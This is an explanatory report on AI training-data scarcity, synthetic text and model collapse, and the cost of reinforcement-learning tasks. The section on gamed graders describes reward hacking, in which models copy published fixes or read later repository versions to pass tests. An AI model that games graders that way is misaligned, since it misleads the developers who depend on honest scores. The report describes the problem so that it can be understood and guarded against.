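Model-written text also dilutes the web. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it filters out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, because such text mostly rewords what the training set already contains.

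### Languages with little text

The amount of text on the web varies widely by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites figures from the tracking firm W3Techs that put Chinese at 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. At that share, the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens would include under 7 trillion in Chinese, and perhaps 1 to 3 trillion would remain after filtering.

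That is a crude estimate and probably too low. W3Techs counts websites, not words, and surveys of languages on the web disagree widely. One that Villalobos and colleagues cite puts English at only about 20%. A lot of Chinese writing is also in apps such as WeChat, the main messaging service, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which don't share their data with outside developers. Stan reports that Chinese publishers have begun to ban AI training too. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing, energy, health care and finance.

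Chinese companies are close to the frontier despite the shortage of Chinese text. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model is roughly three to six months behind the strongest closed models. A model can learn programming or algebra from English text and then use it in Chinese, but it can't do this for facts that people have written down only in Chinese.

The shortage of human-written text is worse for smaller languages. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Solar Open's developers, who focused on Korean, made up part of their shortage with model-written text, which accounted for as much as 64% of the training mix in the later phases of pretraining.

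### Reading the same text again

Training on the same text repeatedly accounts for most of the 300 trillion, so the estimate depends heavily on how well repetition works. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the main experiments in 2023, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were new. A model trained four times on a quarter of the text performed about as well as a model trained once on all of it. Beyond four passes, the benefit of repetition fell quickly and eventually disappeared.

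They also fitted a formula that converts repeated passes into an equivalent amount of new text. Repetition can stretch a dataset by at most 3 to 15 times under that formula. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at five times, because approaching 15 would take a very large number of wasteful passes, and developers typically make one to four. They also cite a filtering experiment in which repeating the best 10% of a web crawl worked as well as adding the rest of it.

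The largest models today have hundreds of times more parameters than the ones Muennighoff and colleagues trained. Bigger models can memorise text more easily, so they may learn less from a third or fourth pass over the same text. If repetition added nothing, the stock would shrink to 60 to 100 trillion tokens, and at 1.5-fold growth training sets would reach that size between 2027 and 2029.

A developer that runs out of text can also train a larger model on the same text. The gains level off, because a larger model doesn't reduce the error caused by having too little text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still improve by as much as they normally would from a hundredfold increase in compute.

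Better preparation can also reduce the amount of text a model needs. *No Second Run* describes a team that stopped two trial runs early, fixed problems in the data and the software, and started again. The final run averaged 56.8 points on 22 benchmarks after 1 trillion tokens, while the second trial had needed 3 trillion to reach 56.5. The team changed both the data and the training recipe, so the threefold saving can't be attributed to better text alone.

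### Private text, images and video

Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. For messaging, they multiplied the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020 by about 4.5 tokens each, which gives 165 trillion tokens a year. Adding all of this text to the indexed web would delay the date when human-written training text runs out by about a year and a half.

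In practice no developer could get all of it, because several competing companies hold the data and people wrote those messages without expecting anyone to train on them. The average chat message is also probably less useful for training than the average web page. Some companies do train on data they hold. Meta, for example, trains on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets, but Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' calls.

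Paying people to write isn't a realistic way to make up a shortage of pretraining text. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Images and video could add more, but the amount depends on how many tokens a picture counts for. A picture holds at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while the software that feeds images to models often uses hundreds. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise. They estimated 300 trillion tokens for all images and 1,350 trillion for video, too little in their view to prevent a bottleneck. Their video figure looks low even on their own assumptions. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years at 30 tokens a second comes to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Correcting this would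 raise the total for video to about 4,000 trillion.

Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2025. Using the token counts of existing image software, it estimated that images, video and audio could increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for pretraining sets to keep growing until 2030. The estimate assumes that a token of video is about as valuable for training as a token of text. Epoch AI noted that models still did worse at questions about pictures than about text, which makes the assumption doubtful.

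### "Peak data"

In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% chance that a data shortage would stall the scaling of AI. The best-known warning came in December 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that the world had reached "peak data". Elon Musk soon claimed that AI companies had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes both men and rejects their claims. OpenMined builds tools for using private data without exposing it, so it has a stake in the answer.

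Musk's version doesn't fit the numbers. Llama 3's training set, one of the largest of 2024 with a published size, was about 5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, or 15% to 25% of the good text if each text is counted once. Sutskever's point is better supported. The stock grows by less than 10% a year while training sets grow by 50% or more, so pretraining can't keep scaling on new human text for long.

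Developers mostly treated this as a problem they could work around. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature in late 2024 that the company also used non-public data from partners, synthetic data and data from paid AI trainers. Villalobos said he didn't think anyone at the large companies was panicking. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists a shortage of suitable pretraining data first among possible bottlenecks, and leaves open whether it would stop progress for years or only slow it down.

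AI has improved a great deal since Sutskever's remark, but much of the improvement came from later stages of training, so it doesn't show that pretraining could still improve models. The prediction error of OpenAI's base models is better evidence. It plateaued for a long time up to GPT-5.2, which is roughly what a shortage of new text would look like, but it has fallen sharply since then, which doesn't fit a shortage. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found more text, made better text or learned to get more out of the text it had.

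## Can AI-generated text replace human text in training?

Some developers, such as the team behind Solar Open, already train on large amounts of model-generated text. A developer with enough compute can produce any amount of it, so the shortage of human text would stop mattering if models learned as much from generated text as from new human writing. Experiments so far suggest that generated text works well as a supplement, making a fixed stock of human text go several times further, but works badly as a replacement.

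### How models write training text

The most direct method is to prompt a model to write something new. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, a collection of short stories in kindergarten-level English, and models with under 10 million parameters learned to write coherent, simple sentences from it. Cosmopedia is larger, with over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that an open model wrote on chosen topics. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* that text made this way inherits the gaps and mistakes of the model that wrote it, because all the content comes from that model's parameters, and that the best models for the task are expensive to run.

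In rephrasing, a model restates a real web page in another form. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) give the example of a sentence about the Delphi method, a forecasting technique that came out of the American military in the 1950s and 1960s, rewritten as a question and answer about the method's origin. Because the page already contains the facts, a fairly small model can do the rephrasing. Maini and Dorna's team reports that by 2025 the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 were using rephrased text or describing gains from it.

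Recycling applies the same idea to pages that quality filters throw away. Yu and Xiong's earlier *RePro* (2026) trained a model with only 1 billion parameters to clean up such pages, using reinforcement learning with rewards for better writing and for keeping the original's meaning, structure and length. Nearly two-thirds of the recycled text that passed the filter came from pages that had failed it.

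Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, overlaps with all of these, because text from a stronger model carries some of that model's knowledge whatever the format. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, note that the benefit is large at first but that the student's performance quickly converges to the teacher's. Distillation is therefore useful to a company trying to catch up, but the company with the best model has no teacher. The experiments that matter most for the frontier are those where the model generating the text knows no more than the model being trained.

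### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that sets in when each model in a series trains on text from the one before. Rare content goes first. Suppose that one document in 100,000 mentions an obscure fact, and that a model which has learned the exact frequencies writes 100,000 documents for its successor. On average one of them will mention the fact, but the chance that none does is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

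If a model is trained only on text from an earlier model, and that text doesn't contain a particular fact, the new model never sees the fact and cannot pass it on. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that in a simplified case, where each generation learns perfectly from a finite sample of the previous one's output, the series ends with a model that always produces the same output.

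The researchers also tested a real language model, Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 115 to 34. Then they had it continue passages from those articles until it had produced a dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that output and repeated the process. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote slightly garbled text about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every generation, performance declined only slightly.

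Two features of the experiment probably made the collapse faster than it would otherwise have been. The model was tiny, and it generated text by beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. (The researchers did check whether repeated phrases were to blame. Penalising repetition made the later models worse.)

Software settings can speed up collapse too. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output for several generations. In one model, the share of four-word phrases that were distinct fell from 0.98 to 0.15 within three generations when the software reused the same random numbers for every request and every generation. With new random numbers each generation, it fell only to 0.95. Beam search doesn't draw random numbers, so reusing them can't explain the 2024 result, but some reports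 of rapid collapse may partly reflect this programming choice. Even with new random numbers each generation, five of the eight models drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent.

### Adding model-written text instead of replacing human text

The 2024 experiment mostly discarded the human text after the first generation. Developers have no reason to do that, since they can keep their old copies of the web. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared two ways of training a series of models on TinyStories. Each model's output either replaced the previous dataset or was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Replacing the data raised the prediction error with every generation for all four models tested (9 million to 125 million parameters). Adding to it kept the error steady or lowered it.

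The models trained on accumulated data also saw more text, which could have explained the difference. So the researchers ran a third version, in which the dataset grew just as fast but consisted entirely of the latest model's output. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. A simplified mathematical version, with straight-line fits in place of language models, shows the same ordering. After $n$ generations the error is proportional to

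$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 = n}_{\text{replace}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i} \approx \ln n}_{\text{replace with a growing set}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64}_{\text{accumulate (upper bound)}}$$

Only the last sum stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

The result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues is a good reply to the fear that model-written text will ruin all future models, but it has limits. The "original" data in their language experiment were stories written by GPT models, so the test gives little evidence about the strange and rare material on the real web. When they repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Their theory also counts only unlimited growth in error as collapse, so a model that avoids collapse could still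 be worse than one trained on clean human text.

Other researchers are less optimistic about mixing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and suggests that developers may need to add fresh human data at every round. The kind of synthetic text also seems to matter. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no degradation after one round of training on rephrased pages mixed with human text, but model-written textbook-style text produced the pattern that collapse theory predicts. A one-round test is much less demanding than a nine-round test, but it is closer to what developers do.

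### How far rewriting stretches human text

Avoiding collapse only means that a model doesn't get worse. The important question for forecasts is how much fresh human text the rewritten text can replace. The table compares five attempts to answer it. BeyondWeb is Maini and Dorna's rephrasing method, and SynPro is the one Yu and Xiong describe in *Generating Pretraining Tokens*. The last row comes from *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

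| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Human text used | Main gain | Where the gain levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondWeb | 8 billion | 60% of all training tokens | Matched web-only training with 7.7 times fewer tokens | Rephrasing models above 3 billion parameters helped little |
| RePro | 2.8 billion | 7.2 or 14.4 billion tokens | Benchmark scores 4% to 15% higher | Scores fell at three recycled tokens per human token |
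| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | 3 billion | 10 or 50 billion tokens | 42% to 48% of the gain from having far more human text | Gain shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8 at the larger scale |
| SynPro | 2 billion | 0.8 to 4 billion tokens | Worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as repetition | Stopped improving after about three rounds of rewriting |
| Rewriting with a fixed stock | 3 billion | 5 billion tokens | Beat the best human-only run at every model size | Error fell only about 0.4% between the two largest budgets |

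BeyondWeb has the largest models and the most striking figure, but that figure overstates the benefit of rephrasing because BeyondWeb rephrased carefully selected web text, while the comparison text was only lightly filtered. A smaller test by Maini and colleagues is fairer. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and limited the supply of distinct human text to 10 billion. Using the human text twice gave an average benchmark score of 45.5%, while filling the other half with BeyondWeb's rephrased text gave 50.4%. Training on 20 billion tokens of human text without that limit gave only 46.2%, so the benefit of the rephrased text must have come from more than added volume.

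One possibility is outside knowledge, because the rephrasing model had itself read far more than 10 billion tokens. Maini and colleagues have some evidence against this. They compared four rephrasing models, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the most useful text. They also found that plain summaries of web pages taught a model almost as much as Cosmopedia, which suggests that packing more information into each token accounts for part of the benefit. Another part is probably format. Less than 3% of web text is conversational, by their estimate, and benchmarks consist mostly of questions and answers. (The team works for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result.)

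Yang and colleagues used no outside knowledge. Their method finds pairs of related documents in the human text, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and trains a model to produce one from the other. The model then writes new documents from old ones, and a new model trains on the human and synthetic text together. With 10 billion human tokens and 75 billion synthetic ones, the average score on question-answering tests was 2.3 points higher than with repetition of the human text alone. Training on 200 billion tokens of distinct human text would have raised it 5.5 points. So a model can produce useful training text from a fixed collection without a teacher, but here the gain was less than half of what more human text would have provided.

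At the larger scale, Yang and colleagues used 50 billion human tokens and compared their method with a model trained on 482 billion. The method captured 48% of the gain from the additional data, but the whole gain was only 1.7 points. Scores on several of the tests had stopped improving with more data at that scale, so the smaller gain may reflect the tests more than the method.

Yu and Xiong report the best ratio of synthetic to human text with their method, SynPro. It trains a model on a small collection of human text until the model stops improving, retrains the rewriting model to produce the text that would help most at that point, adds the new text to the old and starts again. They measure the benefit in "effective tokens", the amount of distinct human text that would give the same score if the model read it once. With 0.8 billion human tokens, a model with 400 million parameters reached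 6.6 billion effective tokens by repeating that text and 34.1 billion with SynPro. A model with 2 billion parameters, trained with SynPro on 4 billion human tokens, scored slightly higher than a model trained on about 70 billion distinct human tokens.

Most of that lead comes from tests of common sense and science knowledge. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, SynPro trailed the models with more human text at every size. This is consistent with SynPro's focus on making text useful, since the rewriting model was rewarded partly for text that helped on FLAN, a collection of worked tasks that includes many question-and-answer exercises. Human text may still be better for learning the patterns of ordinary writing.

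### Scaling laws for rewritten text

These results all come from models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Roberts and colleagues tried to make the extrapolation less of a guess by adding rewritten text to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for prediction error:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R, D, T)$$

$N$ is still the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $R$ is the share of those tokens that a model rewrote, and $T$ is the amount of distinct human text. The minimum error $E$ now depends on $R$, because rewritten text differs from the text the model will later predict. $F$ is a penalty for training on the same human text more than once.

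Rewriting also costs compute, which most earlier work ignored:

$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

$N_r$ is the size of the rewriting model. If that model is as large as the model in training, a rewritten token takes two-thirds more compute than a human one.

Roberts and colleagues first considered a developer with plenty of human text and a ready-made rewriting model. For general web text, the best share of rewritten tokens rose from under 10% at $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations to 32% at $10^{22}$. They fitted the formula to runs of up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, then trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 33 times as much compute. Its error was within 1.1% of the forecast, which is impressive for such a large extrapolation. The formula predicts that the best share for general web text will level off at about a third, even with much more compute. Other studies they review also found that the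 best share was near 30%.

They then restricted the human text to 5 billion tokens. The rewriting model was the same size as the one being trained and had learned almost entirely from the same text, though a stronger model rewrote 1,000 documents as examples for it. This setup is the closest to a frontier company's situation. Models trained on human text alone started to overfit once the training budget exceeded three passes over it. With rewritten text added, the largest of these models kept improving, and the share of rewritten text that worked best for it rose from 13% at a budget of three passes to 71% at 24. For question answering, human text alone was still better up to six passes.

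Rewriting helped less when the researchers started from a stronger web collection. Large companies already filter their text heavily, so they would probably gain less from rewriting. Another group they cite found that synthetic mathematics text stopped helping at around 300 billion tokens, and that larger models needed less of it.

If SynPro's gains held at the frontier, the usable stock would be three to five times Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens, which already allows for repetition. That would delay the limit by three or four years if training sets grew 1.5-fold a year, and by one or two years if they grew 2.7-fold. Nobody has published a test near that scale. Even if the gains held, rewriting would only postpone the problem, because the stock of human text is nearly fixed.

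### Can a model produce information it doesn't have?

A common objection is that a model can only rearrange what it has already learned, so its output can't teach anything new. Information theory has an exact version of this. Let $W$ stand for facts about the world, $D$ for the human text, and $S$ for synthetic text that a model makes from $D$ and random numbers. Then

$$I(W; S) \leq I(W; D)$$

where $I(X; Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. No amount of rewriting can tell a reader more about the world than the original text did.

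The objection holds for facts. One of the human documents in Yang and colleagues' dataset was a forum post about coffee in San Diego, whose writer thought one café had good beans and average baristas. A synthetic version described the baristas as amazing and added a precise-sounding count of the city's coffee shops. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents when the model had learned from 10 billion human tokens, 8.7% when it had learned from 50 billion, and 1.8% of real documents. More human text made the synthetic text more accurate, so the method works worst where human text is scarcest. Rare knowledge is especially at risk because models get it wrong and model collapse removes it first.

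The inequality limits what the text contains, though, and a model never learns all of that. Seeing a fact as a sentence, then as a question, then as part of a comparison can teach a model something it missed the first time. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on data that another model had partly rewritten. The new model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriting model did, with about a tenth of the training compute, so the rewriting model's ability wasn't an upper limit.

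Code was one of the exceptions. The rewriting model had trained on better code than the new model was trained on, and it stayed well ahead. The new model still learned a lot from the rewritten text. Training on that text alone cut its prediction error from 1.04 to 0.53 on coding tests and from 1.33 to 0.80 on mathematics. In those subjects the gain looks like ordinary distillation, which a company without a stronger teacher model couldn't repeat.

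The objection fails when a model can search for answers and something outside the model can check them. A model that is bad at factoring can guess pairs of numbers, and a calculator can check each pair by multiplying. After enough guesses, the developer has a correct example, such as 8,051 = 83 × 97, that may appear nowhere in the training text. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the answer already followed from the rules of arithmetic. But the model didn't have the answer before the search, and it can learn from it afterwards. Reinforcement learning on graded attempts works this way, and so do the computer-checked proofs in which models have settled open questions in mathematics.

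The usefulness of AI-generated training text depends heavily on how well it can be checked. SynPro used a small model to judge whether each rewritten question and answer agreed with the source page, which raised the share of faithful rewrites from about 35% to 96%. Without the reward for faithfulness, the method lost more than half of its effective tokens. Such a judge can catch an invented detail, but it can't confirm a fact that isn't on the page. Checking a new claim about a protein or a customer requires an experiment or a person who knows the answer, and both cost far more than checking arithmetic with a calculator.

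## What does it cost to build the tasks that models now practise on?

Arithmetic is easy to check, which is one reason reinforcement learning for reasoning started with mathematics problems. Developers now also want models that can fix software, update customer records and prepare slides. Each of these skills requires a realistic place to practise, a goal and a dependable way to score the result. In January 2026, industry insiders put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, which is small compared with what the compute for training on a task can cost. The cost of covering the whole economy depends mainly on how many tasks each occupation would need, which nobody knows.

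### One task from start to finish

A builder can turn a past bug fix in an open-source program into a task by packaging the code as it stood just before the fix, along with the tools to edit and run it. The prompt describes the bug. The grader runs the tests that failed before the fix, which should now pass, and those that already passed, which should still pass.

The model attempts the task many times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. Suppose there are 64 attempts and 4 of them pass. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, compares each attempt with the average of its group:

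$$a_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ passed and 0 if it failed, and $\bar{r}$ is the share that passed. With 4 passes $\bar{r}$ is 0.0625, so each pass gets a score of +0.94 and each failure gets −0.06. (GRPO also rescales these scores, which doesn't affect the point.) The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts slightly less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same score, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that found the bug. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts.

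If every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt passes, every $a_i$ in the formula is 0, so the model learns nothing from the task. At a pass rate of $p$, the average of $a_i^2$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a task to have a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{64}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. That comes to 73% at a pass rate of 2% but only 6% at 0.1%, so at the lower rate a developer would pay for about 16 batches of 64 attempts, on average, to see one success.

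A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, perhaps because the prompt leaves out something the tests require. Builders can check for this by asking a second person to solve the task without seeing the answer. Some tasks with a zero pass rate are worth keeping, because a model may start to solve them after learning from easier ones. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%.

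If each of the 64 attempts runs to 100,000 tokens, a prompt of a few hundred words yields 6.4 million tokens of practice. DeepSeek R1's training also drew a large amount of practice from a small set of human-made problems. For office work, this ratio understates the human effort, most of which goes into the environment and the grader.

### What suppliers charge

The range of $200 to $2,000 per task comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The environment can cost extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the workplace messaging app, costs around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the website copy adds about $67 per task and the Slack copy adds $1,000.

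*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, its web-browsing assistant. At $20,000 each, the copies cost only several million dollars in total. The market for code is different because setting up a repository is cheap but good private code is scarce. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their code.

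Most of the money goes to people. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the doctors, lawyers and other specialists it hires on contract, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese in Qiezi's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). No program can tell whether a slide deck is good, for example, so a supplier may hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each attempt, and to test the copy of PowerPoint that the model practises in. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026), which uses this example, estimates that American suppliers' trade in data with Chinese AI companies is worth roughly half a billion dollars, part of it from RL environments.

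Suppliers can sell the same task many times at almost no extra cost. Buyers who want a task to themselves pay four to five times as much. A task loses value as models improve, so suppliers have a reason to sell it widely and soon.

*SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese write-up of a July 2026 podcast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price AI companies pay for the best software tasks has risen to more than $10,000. These tasks can take an engineer days to design, according to the write-up.

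### Compute per task

Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks, argues that buyers should worry less about these prices and more about the compute they spend on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made the estimate in August 2025, when an attempt at a frontier task ran to about 100,000 tokens. Attempts were getting five times longer each year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens. They valued the tokens at what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, $15 per million, and assumed 64 attempts:

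$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 64 \times 15}{1{,}000{,}000} = 480 \text{ dollars per training run}$$

Developers use a task in research runs as well as in the final one. Assuming five runs in all gives $2,400 per task.

Tokens sell for much more than they cost to produce. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that margin, $2,400 of tokens would cost about $360 to produce. But Erdil and colleagues deliberately used the selling price, because compute spent on training can't also serve customers. For a company like Anthropic, which told investors that demand exceeded its compute, the selling price is a fair measure of the revenue it gives up by training.

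In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, independently guessed that attempts at each task would cost $10 to $1,000 in one run, a wide range around the previous estimate. It assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

Erdil and colleagues argue for fewer and better tasks because a bad task wastes the $2,400 of compute as well as the purchase price. If, for example, 40% of $100 tasks and 90% of $1,000 tasks were usable, each usable task would cost $6,250 at the lower price and about $3,800 at the higher one, including compute. Erdil and colleagues expected AI companies to be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

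The five-figure prices for top coding tasks fit that forecast, but Mechanize's staff described a different market in a recorded 2026 discussion, *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*. The engineer Stephen Yang said that AI companies want very large numbers of cheaper RL tasks, and pay more per task for the private tests they use to compare versions of a model. Erdil, the company's technical chief, added that a training run uses each task only a couple of times, because models learn better from variety, and so uses fairly little compute per task. $2,400 therefore looks more like a figure for the most valuable tasks than an average.

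### Gamed graders and quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees were most concerned about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model might look up the published solution, or read later versions of the repository, which contain the fix. The training algorithm can't distinguish this from a real solution. If the model had cheated on one of the four passing attempts in the earlier example, a quarter of the positive credit would have gone to cheating. On a hard task, a cheat that works every time will soon crowd out honest attempts that rarely work. Models hack rewards less than they used to, but builders still check a grader many times before they trust it.

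A grader can also be too crude. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is much easier to maintain. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that a simple scoring script can't measure whether an AI would make an effective lawyer, since that depends on building good arguments, using context and winning in court.

Mechanize built a test that shows how much a grader has to check. It gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old Nintendo games console. The console always produces the same pictures from the same game and button presses, so software can grade a model's emulator by comparing its pictures with those from a perfect one. The models mostly checked their own work by letting a game start up. Some pressed a button to get past the menu, but none played a game. Their emulators typically started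 games well but performed very poorly once play began, so a grader that checked only the opening screens would have rewarded broken software.

Management is the main difficulty in building such graders in large numbers. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. For example, a contractor may hand the work to a chatbot. Another founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing enough good tasks. A lab researcher complained that many suppliers let AI write buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

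Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that building these tasks takes full-time specialists who spend months on one set. They were hiring engineers to do this work, so they had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but buyers without that interest also describe quality control as the bottleneck.

### How much AI companies spend

Estimates of total spending differ more than tenfold. The research firm Gartner forecasts that spending on data for AI will rise from under $1 billion in 2025 to almost $6.5 billion in 2027, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. But *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article, cites rough estimates by investors and insiders of over $10 billion for 2025 alone. The analysts in Xu's summary expect AI companies to budget well over $10 billion in 2026 for RL data alone.

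Gartner's figure for 2025 is either too low or covers only part of the market, because Surge AI's revenue alone exceeded it. The highest estimate is hard to confirm from suppliers' accounts. In the summer of 2026, according to TechCrunch figures reported by Inc. Russia, annualised revenue was $2 billion at Mercor, over $1 billion at Handshake and $500 million at Micro1. The total of about $3.5 billion includes what the three companies pay their contractors, and some of it is for work other than RL tasks. Surge, dozens of smaller suppliers and the AI companies' own data teams would have to account for the rest of the estimate.

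Spending by individual companies is also unclear. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be less than $1 billion.

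Even $1 billion spent on building tasks would be small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

Some suppliers have started to buy companies' internal data, including emails, documents and chat logs. Micro1 said in 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on this data within a year and resell it to AI developers. It pays $100,000 to $2 million for the records of a medium-sized company, so the budget would cover between 500 and 10,000 companies of that size. One use is to give a model a company's records up to a certain date and let it practise working there from that point on.

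### Covering the whole economy

Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Foody runs Mercor, which would like to build tasks for all of them. Suppose each occupation needs 2,000 tasks, and each task costs $1,000 to build and $2,400 in compute:

$$800 \times 2{,}000 \times (1{,}000 + 2{,}400) \approx 5.4 \text{ billion dollars}$$

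Anthropic could afford that. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

The 2,000 is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it.

| What changes | Number of tasks | Cost per task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 million | $3,400 | $5.4 billion |
| $200 to build, $10 of compute | 1.6 million | $210 | $0.3 billion |
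| $20,000 to build | 1.6 million | $22,400 | $36 billion |
| 24,667 tasks per occupation | 19.7 million | $3,400 | $67 billion |
| 200,000 tasks per occupation | 160 million | $3,400 | $544 billion |

Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Programming is only one of the 800 occupations, or at most a few of them, and those tasks did not cover all of it. So 2,000 looks low if models must learn every occupation separately. It may be far too high if skills carry over between occupations, since people in hundreds of them write emails, fill in spreadsheets and search databases.

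Foody gives a reason why the number of tasks could be very large. An agent needs to know how a kind of task is done and also how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. The number of tasks grows with the number of companies if a model has to practise each company's version, but hardly grows if the model can learn the differences by reading a manual.

The price of each task affects the total much less than the number of tasks does. If every task cost as much to build as the rare $20,000 ones, the total would be about a fifteenth of the $544 billion that 100 times more tasks would cost. That $544 billion is more than 13 years of Anthropic's compute spending at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years of the recent growth, about fourfold a year, would take annual spending past $544 billion, but few investors would count on that. Several developers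 could share the $160 billion of building costs by buying the same tasks, but each would have to pay for its own compute.

The calculation also leaves out some costs. Copies of applications add little, since 1,000 of them at $300,000 each would cost $300 million. Tasks need replacing as models master them, so at least part of the cost recurs. The largest omission is physical work. Kourabi and Patel point out that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000 in one training run.

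Experts' time seems to be a smaller constraint than money. If each task takes a day to write, writing 1.6 million tasks would take about 7,000 people a year, and writing 160 million would take about 700,000. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts. Checking the work of 700,000 people would be much harder than finding them.

### Can AI build the tasks?

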